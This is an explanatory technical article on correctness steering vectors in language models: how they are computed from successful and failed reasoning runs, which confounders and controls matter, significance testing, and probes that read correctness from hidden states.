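# Steering vectors built from successful and failed reasoning runs

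## How a vector is built from successful and failed reasoning runs

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal state while it generates text, to change its output. Earlier work used such vectors to make a model's output more honest or happier in tone. A correctness vector is a steering vector built from the model's own successes and failures. Researchers let a model attempt many problems, sort the attempts by whether the final answer was right, and average the internal state over each group. They subtract the average for failed attempts from the average for successful ones, then add the difference to the internal state while the model works on new problems, hoping it will solve more of them. The method requires problems whose answers someone can check, but it doesn't change the model's weights or require anyone to describe good reasoning.

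Several groups report that steering raises accuracy. The model may be reasoning better, or it may be writing out more steps, putting its answer in a form that the grader recognises, or committing more firmly to an answer it was already likely to give. Which explanation is right depends largely on how the researchers built the vector.

### What the model computes as it writes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the list at one token by itself. Neither part overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out in a survey of methods for changing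 models from the inside:

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}) + \text{feedforward}\big(x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l})\big)$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the residual stream, the running sum that enters layer $l$. The set of numbers the model holds at a given layer and token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Since later layers all read from the same sum, a vector added at one layer reaches every later layer and, through attention, later tokens.

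Models solve hard problems more often when they write out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers have trained some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to do this at length. A reasoning run, also called a trajectory or trace, is the text a model writes in one attempt at a problem, from the first token to the final answer.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, showed that a vector can change how a reasoning run unfolds. They worked with small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They averaged the activations in passages where a model drops one approach and tries another, then subtracted the average over the whole dataset. On 50 unseen tasks, the models backtracked more when the researchers added this vector and less when they subtracted it. Expressions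 of uncertainty responded in the same way. The researchers had labelled passages by a visible habit. A correctness vector is computed in the same way but from runs labelled only by outcome, so nobody knows in advance which habit, if any, the vector will represent.

### From graded runs to a tested vector

Researchers first collect many reasoning runs from the model. If the model always picks its most probable next token (greedy decoding), every run on a problem comes out the same, so each problem supplies either a correct run or an incorrect one. To get both kinds for one problem, researchers have to let the model choose tokens partly at random, with the amount of randomness set by the temperature. *ContraPrompt* (2026), which compares better and worse runs in order to rewrite prompts, uses a temperature of 1.0 because retries at lower temperatures converge on the same output and leave nothing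 to compare. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses greedy decoding, with one run per problem and a prompt that tells the model to answer directly, without explanation.

Next, a grader marks each run's final answer as right or wrong. Even when a problem has a single numerical answer, a careless grader puts runs in the wrong group. For example, a rule that takes the last number in the text will read "33" from a solution that correctly ends in 109/33. Dutta and colleagues compare answers as text, then as numbers, then as algebraic expressions. If an answer still counts as wrong, a separate, unsteered call of the same model copies it out for another comparison, which can only change a wrong mark to a right one. Grading errors affect the vector as well as the score. When a grader misses a right answer because of its format, that run enters the failed group, and the difference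 between the two groups' averages then partly reflects that format.

Researchers also have to choose which activations to use, since a 32-layer model that writes 500 tokens produces 16,000 residual-stream activations in a single run. They usually choose middle or later layers. *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich, 2025), an early application of the idea, steers at the middle layer. *Learning to Ponder* (2025), which contrasts deliberate with direct reasoning instead of right with wrong, reports that layers 16 to 24 of 32 work best for mathematics. Venhoff and colleagues estimated how far the vector would shift next-token probabilities at each layer and chose the layer with the largest effect, skipping early layers, where activations mostly reflect which token is present. Dutta and colleagues steer eight individual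 attention heads near the top of the network, choosing those where a push towards correctness most promotes the tokens that right answers tend to begin with.

Averaging and subtracting then give a vector $v$. The researchers multiply it by a steering strength $\alpha$ and add it to the activation $h$ at the chosen place:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

No theory predicts the right strength $\alpha$, so researchers try several values on development problems that are separate from both the runs used to build the vector and the final test. If $\alpha$ is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text turns to nonsense. The units of $\alpha$ differ between papers. When $v$ is a plain difference of averages, a strength of 1 moves the average state of the wrong runs exactly onto the average state of the right runs. Dutta and colleagues measure $\alpha$ in standard deviations of each head's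 own activations along the direction, and in one comparison of layers they used 15.66 for Llama-3.1-8B and 25.53 for Qwen3-4B. Shifts of that size take a head far outside its normal range on the fitting problems, so the steered model is not reproducing the internal state of a typical right run.

The last step is to compare the steered and unsteered models on problems that weren't used in any earlier step. Choosing these problems takes some care. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. Two puzzles with the same target and slightly different numbers can have the same solution, so they put all puzzles with the same target on the same side of the split between test problems and the rest. They also counted how many problems changed from wrong to right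 under steering and how many changed from right to wrong, because the net change in accuracy can hide how many answers changed.

A fair test also needs a random-vector control, which uses a vector of the same length in a random direction to measure the effect of any disturbance at that spot. On the 500 problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, Dutta and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%, a gain of 21 problems, whereas random directions at the same heads gave 39.7%. When they reversed the sign of the vector, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell to 46.8%, compared with 65.0% for the unsteered model. These controls make it hard to attribute the gain to disturbance alone. But they don't rule out a change of style rather than better reasoning, since a vector that controlled only how much working the model shows could pass both.

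### Five ways to compute the direction

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of thousands, so each run could be plotted as a point on a plane. On problem A, a successful run is at (2, 1) and a failed run is at (1, 1). On problem B, a successful run is at (3, 1) and a failed run is at (2, 0).

**Pooled contrast.** Take all right runs $R$ and all wrong runs $W$, whatever problems they come from, and subtract the averages:

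$$v = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{j \in W} h_j$$

Researchers call this the difference in means, or contrastive activation addition (CAA). On the sheet, the vector is (2.5, 1) minus (1.5, 0.5), which gives (1, 0.5). It separates successful from failed runs only in the sense that it joins the centres of the two groups of points, and the groups may overlap almost entirely. The sampling error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs halve it. More runs don't remove other differences between the groups, such as problem difficulty or answer length.

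**Paired contrast.** Take the difference within each of $N$ problems, and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

The plus marks the right run on problem $i$ and the minus the wrong one. The differences are (1, 0) for problem A and (1, 1) for problem B, and their mean is (1, 0.5) again. The two formulas always agree when every problem contributes one run of each kind, but they can differ when some problems contribute only one kind. Suppose we add an easy problem with a right run at (4, 4) and no wrong run, and a hard one with a wrong run at (0, −4) and no right run. The paired contrast ignores both and stays at (1, 0.5), while the pooled contrast becomes (2, 3) and now mostly reflects which problems are easy. The paired contrast therefore separates right from wrong in a narrower sense, as the average displacement from a failure to a success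 on the same problem.

Steering with the vector (1, 0.5) at strength 2 adds (2, 1) to every state. A new state at (0, 1) moves to (2, 2). The run at (3, 1) would also move, to (5, 2), even though it was already correct.

**First principal component.** Write $d_i$ for the difference on problem $i$ and $\bar{d}$ for the mean difference. Principal component analysis looks for the line along which the differences spread most:

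$$u = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(u \cdot (d_i - \bar{d})\right)^2$$

Højer and colleagues, who report their main results with a component of this kind, expect the contrast between good and poor reasoning to account for much of the variance, so that the main axis of variation points from one to the other. This is an assumption about the data, and one reason it may not hold is that the standard formula subtracts the mean difference, which the paired contrast keeps, before finding the direction of greatest spread. In the example on the sheet, the centred differences are (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), so the component points along (0, 1). Without centring, it would be about (0.85, 0.53), close to the direction of the paired contrast. A component can therefore separate problems by how success and failure differ on them, without separating success from failure.

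The other problem is that the formula doesn't determine the vector's sign. It squares every term, so if $u$ maximises the sum, $-u$ does too. A researcher can choose the sign by checking which direction the correct runs lie in, or by trying both signs on development problems. When Højer and colleagues steered the model Mistral-7B on GSM8K, performance improved at a negative strength. The minus sign alone is little evidence of whether they pushed the activations towards the successful runs or away from them. The component also has length 1 by construction, so they scale it up to match the size of the model's activations.

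**Probe weights.** A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, here whether the run ends in a right answer, from a weighted sum of activations. Training chooses the weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that predict the labels $y_i$ best:

$$(w, b) = \arg\min_{w,\,b} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(y_i,\; w \cdot h_i + b\right)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the prediction is bad. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random right run above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the sheet, a probe that used only the second coordinate would give both right runs a score of 1 and the wrong runs scores of 1 and 0. It would rank the right run higher in two of the four comparisons and tie in the other two, for an AUROC of 0.75. The direction (1, 1) leaves the widest gap between the groups.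 It gives the right runs scores of 3 and 4 and both wrong runs a score of 2, for an AUROC of 1.

This is separation in the everyday sense, with a boundary between the groups. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) uses a probe's weights for measurement, projecting the activations of successful and failed runs onto the numbers that were most informative for the probe. Adding $w$ to an activation is riskier. The vector (1, 1) differs from the (1, 0.5) of the contrasts. A probe may put weight on a number that has the same average in both groups, simply because it cancels noise in another number, and there is no obvious reason why changing that number would help. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that a property can be easy to read from an activation even when the model doesn't use it.

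**Direct optimisation.** Here nobody compares groups of activations. The researchers freeze the model $M$, add an adjustable vector at the chosen place, and change it by gradient descent, a step at a time, so that right answers become more probable:

$$v = \arg\min_{v} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\left(M(h_i + v),\; a_i\right)$$

In Nwadike and colleagues' version, $a_i$ is a valid final answer to puzzle $i$, and the loss is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, given the text the model had already written. They keep the vector with the lowest loss on validation data and only then let the model write new responses with it. The chosen vector may therefore make the right answer more likely after reasoning that is already written, without helping the model reason better.

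This vector depends on what the later layers do with the state, so the four points on the sheet do not determine it at all. It separates right from wrong only at the output, by raising the probability of right answers, and it may point in a quite different direction from the difference between right and wrong runs. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from a different task, in which a model has to treat "City 12345" as a name for London. The vectors found by optimisation lay at a wide angle to the plain difference between the activations for the two names, and training again from another random start gave another direction. If many directions can do the same job, an optimised vector is weak evidence about how the model represents correctness. Optimisation also takes a lot of computation, because it needs repeated forward and backward passes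 through the model. It was practical for Nwadike and colleagues because their model has only three million parameters.

### Choices that differ from paper to paper

Two papers can use the same formula and still measure different things, often because their runs come from different sources. Dutta and colleagues use only text the model itself wrote, so the successful and failed runs have the same source. For direct optimisation, Nwadike and colleagues use the model's own final expression where it is correct and otherwise one from a search program. A second source would be a problem in a contrast of averages, because the vector would also include the difference between the two sources.

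Studies also define failure in different ways. Højer and colleagues considered three options. They asked the model for a wrong answer but dropped the idea, since getting an answer wrong on request is arguably good reasoning. They also used questions the model had answered incorrectly, though they noted that some of those answers were merely unexpected. The third option was strings of 75 random letters, which contain no failed reasoning, so the resulting vector points from noise towards an ordinary task. Their formula uses pairs, but a pair is not a right and a wrong run on the same problem. Nwadike and colleagues label intermediate steps as well as final answers, and count a step as good if the target can still be reached without going back. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, start from right and wrong solutions and then filter them by how the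 answer attends to the reasoning before it. They keep the 80% of right solutions with the most orderly attention and the 80% of wrong ones with the least, so the groups differ by design in attention as well as correctness.

The choice of token may matter most. Dutta and colleagues use the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Two runs on the same problem have exactly the same activation there, so subtracting one from the other would give zero. A vector from that position can only reflect differences between problems the model tends to solve and problems it tends to miss. Chen and colleagues average over the tokens of the reasoning and, separately, over the tokens of the answer, so their vectors take in everything the model wrote, including its phrasing and layout. Nwadike and colleagues use fixed points in each step of the arithmetic, such as the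 operator or the result, where a right and a wrong run are at least doing the same kind of thing.

Papers also differ in when they add the vector. Chen and colleagues apply one vector throughout the reasoning and another throughout the answer. Nwadike and colleagues compare adding a vector once before the first arithmetic step, adding it before every step, and adding it both before every step and after each result. A strength chosen for one schedule does not carry over to another. When the vector is added at every token, each new token attends to earlier states that the vector has already shifted, so an effect that is mild after one addition can build up over several hundred tokens.

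## What else differs between right and wrong runs, and how to control for it

Suppose a model solves 168 of 280 problems on its own and 175 with a correctness vector added. The gain of seven could come from better reasoning, meaning fewer mistakes per step or a better choice of approach. It could also come from a change in the style or length of the working, answers that the grader can now parse, higher confidence in outputs that were already likely, or luck.

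Style and reasoning overlap. Suppose a solution takes $n$ steps, each step goes wrong with probability $e$, and the model never catches a mistake. The chance of a right answer is then

$$(1-e)^n$$

If each step has a 2% chance of being wrong, a 20-step solution succeeds 67% of the time and a 10-step solution 82% of the time. A vector that only made the model terser could therefore raise accuracy by 15 points without making any step more reliable. Whether that counts as better reasoning is partly a matter of definition. If the terser solutions combine two operations in each step and the error rate per step doubles to 4%, accuracy falls back to 66%. A model that checks its own work may do better by writing more. Interpreting a change in length therefore also requires measuring the error rate per step.

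A steering vector can raise a model's score by making it more confident, without improving its reasoning. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% will reach it in about 60% of sampled runs, and a vector that raises the probability to 80% will raise the score on that problem. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has 60%, making the model more confident in its preferred answer lowers the score. Lowering the temperature has much the same effect as such a vector, so a fair comparison tunes the temperature for the unsteered model too. Under greedy decoding, sharpening the probabilities uniformly doesn't change the output, because the most probable token stays the same. Dutta and colleagues used greedy decoding, so uniform sharpening can't explain their gain, but it could still come from a vector that favours committing to an answer over continuing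 to work.

### Problem difficulty in a pooled contrast

A model gets easy problems right more often than hard ones, so a pool of successful runs contains more easy problems than a pool of failures. This can have a large effect on the vector. Suppose the model solves an easy problem in 9 of 10 runs and a hard problem in 1 of 10, and each activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 on the easy problem and 0 on the hard one. The second is 0.2 when the run is correct and 0 otherwise.

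The ten successful runs are nine at (1, 0.2) and one at (0, 0.2), with an average of (0.9, 0.2). The ten failures are one at (1, 0) and nine at (0, 0), with an average of (0.1, 0). The pooled contrast is the difference, (0.8, 0.2). In general, if $c$ is the shift that goes with correctness and $d$ the shift from hard to easy,

$$v_{\text{pooled}} = c + \big[P(\text{easy} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{easy} \mid \text{wrong})\big]\, d$$

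Here the bracket is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. To see how far the vector points from correctness, take the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{(0.8,\,0.2)\cdot(0,\,1)}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2}} = \frac{0.2}{0.825} \approx 0.24$$

That is an angle of 76 degrees. Adding this vector at strength 1 moves a failed run by the full 0.2 along the correctness coordinate, but also most of the way from "hard problem" to "easy problem". Nobody knows in advance what the shift in difficulty does. The model might treat a hard problem as an easy one and answer sooner with fewer checks, which would help on some problems and hurt on others. A random-vector control won't expose this, because a random direction has little to do with difficulty, and moving along a difficulty direction may affect the output.

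The paired contrast gives (0, 0.2) on both problems, so difficulty cancels exactly. But a problem can be used only if it has both a correct and an incorrect run. With ten runs on a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that none fail. A paired vector therefore comes mostly from problems of medium difficulty, and whether it works on the hardest ones has to be tested separately.

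Without pairs, researchers can take equal numbers of right and wrong runs from each band of difficulty. They can also try to remove the unwanted direction afterwards. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does something of this kind for a vector built from selected points in reasoning text. It estimates a set of directions $V_K$ that carry the content of the question and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along them:

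$$h^{\perp} = h - V_K\big(V_K^{\top} h\big)$$

In the example, the unwanted direction is (1, 0), so this subtraction turns (0.8, 0.2) into (0, 0.2). It removes difficulty without affecting correctness because the two are at right angles in the example. If correctness were a shift of (0.1, 0.2), the subtraction would also remove the 0.1 that belongs to correctness.

### What pairing leaves in

A paired contrast removes whatever is constant within a problem but keeps everything that differs between its successful and failed runs, which probably includes length. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested a range of reasoning models on six mathematics benchmarks and found that longer responses were more often wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Responses close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, but the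 trend also held among responses that finished well before it. However, these comparisons pooled all problems, and hard problems tend to produce both longer responses and more errors, so difficulty may explain some of the relation.

In at least one setting, comparing answers to the same question shows the opposite pattern. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. It compares 237 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. In 78% of the pairs, the correct answer stated its conclusion later than the incorrect one. A probe on the model's activations ranked the correct answer higher in 71% of all pairs, but this may not reflect correctness, because the probe scored 76% on the 185 pairs where the incorrect answer stated its conclusion first and 52%, barely above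 guessing, on the other 52. A simple program given only which words occurred in the same 48 tokens of text scored 76% over all the pairs.

These results show that pairing runs on the question can leave a cue that an ordinary word count picks up. They don't prove that the activations held nothing except timing, and 52 pairs is a small sample. A vector built from those pairs would presumably contain a component for "conclude later", whereas one built from runs like Hochlehnert and colleagues' might contain a component for "conclude sooner". If both vectors raised accuracy, it would be odd to call them the same correctness direction.

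**Truncation.** Every trial limits the number of tokens, and a run that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong. The failures therefore include unfinished runs, and a vector that shortens the reasoning can raise the score by letting more runs finish. *Learning to Ponder* limited all methods to 500 new tokens. On MATH-500, its three Qwen models averaged exactly 500.00 tokens with ordinary step-by-step prompting, so every run counted as reaching the limit. With steering and a learned rule for when to stop, the same models averaged about 420 to 426 tokens. Accuracy rose from 26% to 31% for the smallest model and from 51% to 54% for the largest, but fell from 49% to 44% for the middle one. Testing all methods with a higher limit would show how much of these differences came from truncation.

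Truncated runs also distort measurements of length. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), which tests a vector for longer or shorter reasoning, excludes unfinished and endlessly repeating runs from its average length and reports their number separately. It does this because steering towards verbosity can increase such failures, and the failed runs can be disproportionately long. But excluding them can also hide a vector's effect. Suppose a vector lengthens runs of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens by a fifth, to 1,200, 1,800 and 2,400. The longest now exceeds the paper's limit of 2,048 tokens and is excluded, so the average stays at 1,500 and the vector seems to have no effect on length.

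Right and wrong runs on a problem end in different answers, so any average that includes the final tokens also includes that difference. Averaging over many problems with different answers cancels most of it, but leaves whatever right answers have in common, such as being short whole numbers or appearing in a box. The problem is worse with multiple-choice tests, because the same few letters recur. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured how a vector shifts a model between two answers, compared with random vectors of the same length. The effect was 4.94 in standardised units with the original answer encoding (the choice of which symbol stands for which answer), but averaged zero with the encoding reversed. It was large again when the model gave the answers directly (5.49) or through opaque symbols (4.71). One explanation is that the vector pushed towards both a meaning and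 the symbol that had originally stood for it, and the two pushes cancelled when the symbols were swapped.

**A different author.** If another model writes the successful runs, as GPT-5.1 did in one benchmark trial, the contrast also includes differences between the two models. *SteerCheck* (2026), on the evidence needed to credit an effect to a named direction, cites work by Ye and colleagues (2026) in which changing only the source of the activations could change whether steering succeeded. A direct test would be to build a second vector, replacing the outside model's right runs with its wrong ones. If that vector steers about as well, authorship explains the effect better than correctness does.

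### More data makes the average more precise

A larger sample will not remove these differences, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the average difference between the two groups. *Learning to Ponder* has a theorem that, under "mild regularity conditions", the estimated vector converges to the true steering direction, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$ for $N$ problems. But the paper defines the true direction as the expected difference between activations under two prompts, one that opens with "Let's think step by step" and one that opens with "The answer is", so the theorem does not explain why the two groups differ.

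In the example with two problems, the pooled contrast converges to (0.8, 0.2). A million runs would determine that vector to several decimal places, but it would still be 76 degrees from the correctness direction. More runs also would not remove a difference in length from a paired contrast.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. With 200 to 500 training activations, two vectors from fresh samples of the same prompt type had a cosine above 0.99, so the vector for each type had converged. Vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, even though the training questions were the same. All seven types still steered about equally well on average,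 so a vector can be stable and useful without being the only direction, or the right one, for the behaviour it is named after.

### What earlier work found about unreliable vectors

The first large tests of reliability covered attitudes and personality in chat models that are now old. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B on 40 sets of two-option questions. For each set, they built a difference-in-means vector from the activations at the two options and added it at several positive and negative strengths. They then measured how steeply the model's preference for the wanted option rose with the strength on each question. The averages hid large differences between questions. In several sets, the model's preference moved opposite to the intended direction on almost half of the questions.

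They had also randomised which letter stood for the wanted option, so the vector couldn't simply be a direction for "A" over "B". Yet how well it worked still depended on the letter, and on whether the wanted answer was "Yes" or "No". Correctness vectors could have the same problem. Balancing the groups removes a confounder from the vector, but the vector's effect may still depend on that confounder. For example, a vector built from length-matched runs could help only on problems with short solutions.

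Braun and colleagues repeated the test on 36 of these question sets with Llama-2-7B and found that about a third of all questions moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets. They also found that two properties of the training activations predict success: directional agreement, which is the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference, and separability, which is the distance between the two groups along the vector relative to the spread within each group. In a fuller account, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

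*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict part of this. Across 50 behaviours, it found no meaningful relation between the size of the difference between positive and negative activations and how strongly the steered text expressed the trait. I think the two results are compatible only if the size of the difference diverges from how separable the two sets of activations are, which can easily happen.

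Two groups can be far apart and still overlap if each is widely scattered, and Braun and colleagues divide the distance between the groups by that scatter. The studies also scored different outcomes, free text in one and a preference between two options in the other.

Both predictors are also easy to apply to correctness vectors. A model can fail in different ways, such as misreading one problem and making a multiplication error on another. If the change from failure to success differs between problems, the paired differences will point in scattered directions, and their average will describe none of them well. A researcher can compute how closely the paired differences agree before steering anything.

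### Matching a control to each reading

Each control below tests one reading of a gain, and a gain that survives it still leaves something open.

| Reading of the gain | Control | Still open if the gain survives |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance helps | Several random vectors of the same length | Style, format and confidence |
| The vector replaces an instruction | A prompt or opening words that ask for the same change | Whether a better prompt exists |
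| The grader now finds the answer | Lenient re-grading of steered and unsteered runs | Length and confidence |
| More runs finish in time | A higher token limit for both | Other effects of length |
| The working is shorter or longer | Unsteered runs brought to the same length | Other changes of style |
| The model is more confident | The best temperature for the unsteered model | Earlier commitment to an answer |
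| The vector fits one problem set | Tests on other problem sets | Any change that helps everywhere |
| The steps are better | Checks of intermediate steps | Whether the better steps cause the gain |

**Random vectors.** A random vector is a weak control because most directions in a model's activation space have little effect. A stricter control averages the same activation differences after flipping the sign of each at random. The resulting vector comes from real differences between runs but no longer points consistently from wrong to right. *SteerCheck* examines a control of this type and how much of the target direction it retains. This matters because if every pair differed in exactly the same way, any average left after the random flips would still lie along the original line, and scaling it to full length would restore the original vector or its reverse.

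**Prompts.** *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) shows why any trial should include a prompt baseline. It analyses vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. The last-layer vector mainly made certain opening words, such as "To" or "Step", more probable. Starting the answer with such a word by hand recovered a large fraction of the last-layer gain in Qwen models and a smaller but consistent part in Llama models. Vectors in the middle layers often gave strong improvements that were harder to trace, so opening words don't explain all the gains.

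**Grading.** If a strict grader gives the unsteered model 60% and the steered model 65%, but a lenient grader gives both 66%, the vector has only improved how the model formats its answers. Graders that look for an exact match inside a box, as in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, can produce this misleading gain, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend testing whether expressions are equivalent. Højer and colleagues avoided exact matching on their simpler tasks because small models often give a right answer in wordy prose. They instead compared the probabilities of a fixed list of candidate answers. This removes the formatting problem but doesn't test whether the model would write the answer by itself.

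**Length.** Comparing only steered and unsteered runs of the same length can mislead. If a vector shortens every run, a steered run of 800 tokens may come from a harder problem than an unsteered run of 800 tokens. A better control is to change the length of the unsteered runs on the same problems. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) describes a vector that could do this by pushing activations towards or away from the region where the model stops reasoning. In the model tested, strengths up to 0.4 changed the length while accuracy moved by only about 1%, though even 1% matters when the claimed gain is 2.5 points. Above roughly 0.8, the extra length no longer reflected meaningful work.

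**Steps and transfer.** Checking each step is the most direct way to test whether reasoning has improved, but in free-form mathematics a person or another model has to judge the steps, and the judge may reward a tidy style. It is easier to test whether a vector transfers to another task. Højer and colleagues found that a vector from bAbI, a set of short deductive puzzles, raised accuracy on GSM8K almost exactly as much as a vector from GSM8K itself. The vector is therefore unlikely to hold only the content of grade-school word problems, but it could still hold a habit of answering more plainly, which would also transfer.

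### Whether the gain is larger than chance

The 280 problems from the start of this section gave a net gain of seven. How much that is worth depends on how many problems changed in each direction. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, ignores the problems that came out the same way both times. If the vector repairs $b$ problems and spoils $c$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

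Suppose steering repairs 20 problems and spoils 13. The statistic is 49/33, or about 1.48, which gives a p-value of about 0.22. If steering were equally likely to repair or spoil a problem, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. An exact calculation with coin-toss probabilities gives 0.30, so the evidence is weak by either calculation.

Now suppose steering repairs seven problems and spoils none. The formula is unreliable for such small counts, but we can calculate the probability exactly. The chance that seven fair coins all land the same way is $2 \times (1/2)^7$, or about 0.016. Accuracy before and after steering is the same in both cases, but only this one gives much reason to believe in an effect. The gain of 21 problems in 500 that Dutta and colleagues reported would pass the conventional 5% threshold if no more than 114 problems changed outcome in total.

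When the model samples its tokens, some problems change outcome between runs even without steering. If the model solves a problem half the time, two runs will differ on it half the time. Sixty-six such problems would produce 33 changes on average, as many as in the first example, even if only the random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) changed. Comparing one steered run with one unsteered run can't separate this noise from the vector's effect. It helps to run both versions many times and compare their solve rates on each problem.

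Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores varied between seeds with standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on the small competition sets AIME'24 and AMC'23, which contain 30 and 40 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. They advise using at least ten seeds on sets of this size, but some uncertainty remains even then. One of their models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the uncertainty to about 1.5 points, but the difference between two such averages has an uncertainty of about 2.1 points, nearly as large as a gain of 2.5 points. On MATH-500, the same model's standard deviation over three seeds was only 0.3 points.

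Accuracy also varies with the computing cluster and the temperature, as well as with the random seed. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on different clusters, its accuracy on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points. Changing the temperature moved results by up to 15 points. A trial that takes its unsteered baseline from another paper therefore compares two computer set-ups as well as two models. Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-tested OpenRS, a training method with reported gains of 10 to 15 points, and found no statistically significant improvement over the original model. Other trained models improved on AIME'24 but did not keep the gain on the following year's problems.

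A steering vector can also appear to work by chance, because researchers can try many layers and strengths. If a vector does nothing and researchers test 20 independent settings on the same problems, the chance that at least one passes the 5% significance threshold is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the setting on development problems and not changing it after seeing the final test results.

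## How well hidden states reveal whether a run is correct

Researchers can often predict from a model's activations, also called hidden states, whether its answer is right. This is the main reason to expect a correctness vector to work. If the activations of successful and failed runs differ in a consistent direction, shifting a run's activations in that direction might help it succeed. The evidence that activations predict correctness is fairly good, but much of the signal may reflect how hard the problem is rather than how well the model is reasoning.

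### Probing the answers inside a run

Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again, so one run can contain several answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations reveal which of these intermediate answers are correct. They used five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and QwQ-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, the AIME competition and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

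The researchers cut each run into chunks wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new attempt. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the correct answer. The researchers took the last-layer activation at each chunk's final token and trained a small classifier to predict whether the chunk's answer was right. The classifier could have a hidden layer, but for 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the final classifier was a linear probe.

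For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUROC on AIME was above 0.9, though this was based on only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

The accuracy figures are less impressive. On MATH, the probe for the 8B Llama model classified 80% of the test answers correctly, but 77% of the training answers were right, so always predicting "right" would probably have done almost as well. On AIME, the probe's accuracy was 85%, but only 37% of the answers it marked as right were right, and it found 38% of the right answers. Those figures imply that about 12% of the test answers were right, so always predicting "wrong" would have scored about 88%. The AUROC shows that the probe still ranks answers usefully, but its right-or-wrong classifications on AIME are poor.

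Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration. A probe is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives an 80% chance turn out right about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error sorts $N$ predictions into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{mean probability}_b\,\big|$$

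Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. The errors are below 0.1 for 18 of the 24 probes and 0.10 to 0.14 for the other six, four of which are on AIME. The paper describes the errors as below 0.1.

A calibrated probe can be used to stop a model's reasoning early. In a test of the 8B Llama model on MATH, each run stopped at the first intermediate answer to which the probe gave a probability of being correct above 0.85. This used about 24% fewer tokens than full runs, and accuracy was 88.2% compared with 88.6%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 saved 19% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping every run after a fixed number of answers was less accurate, at about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for the probe with the same token budget.

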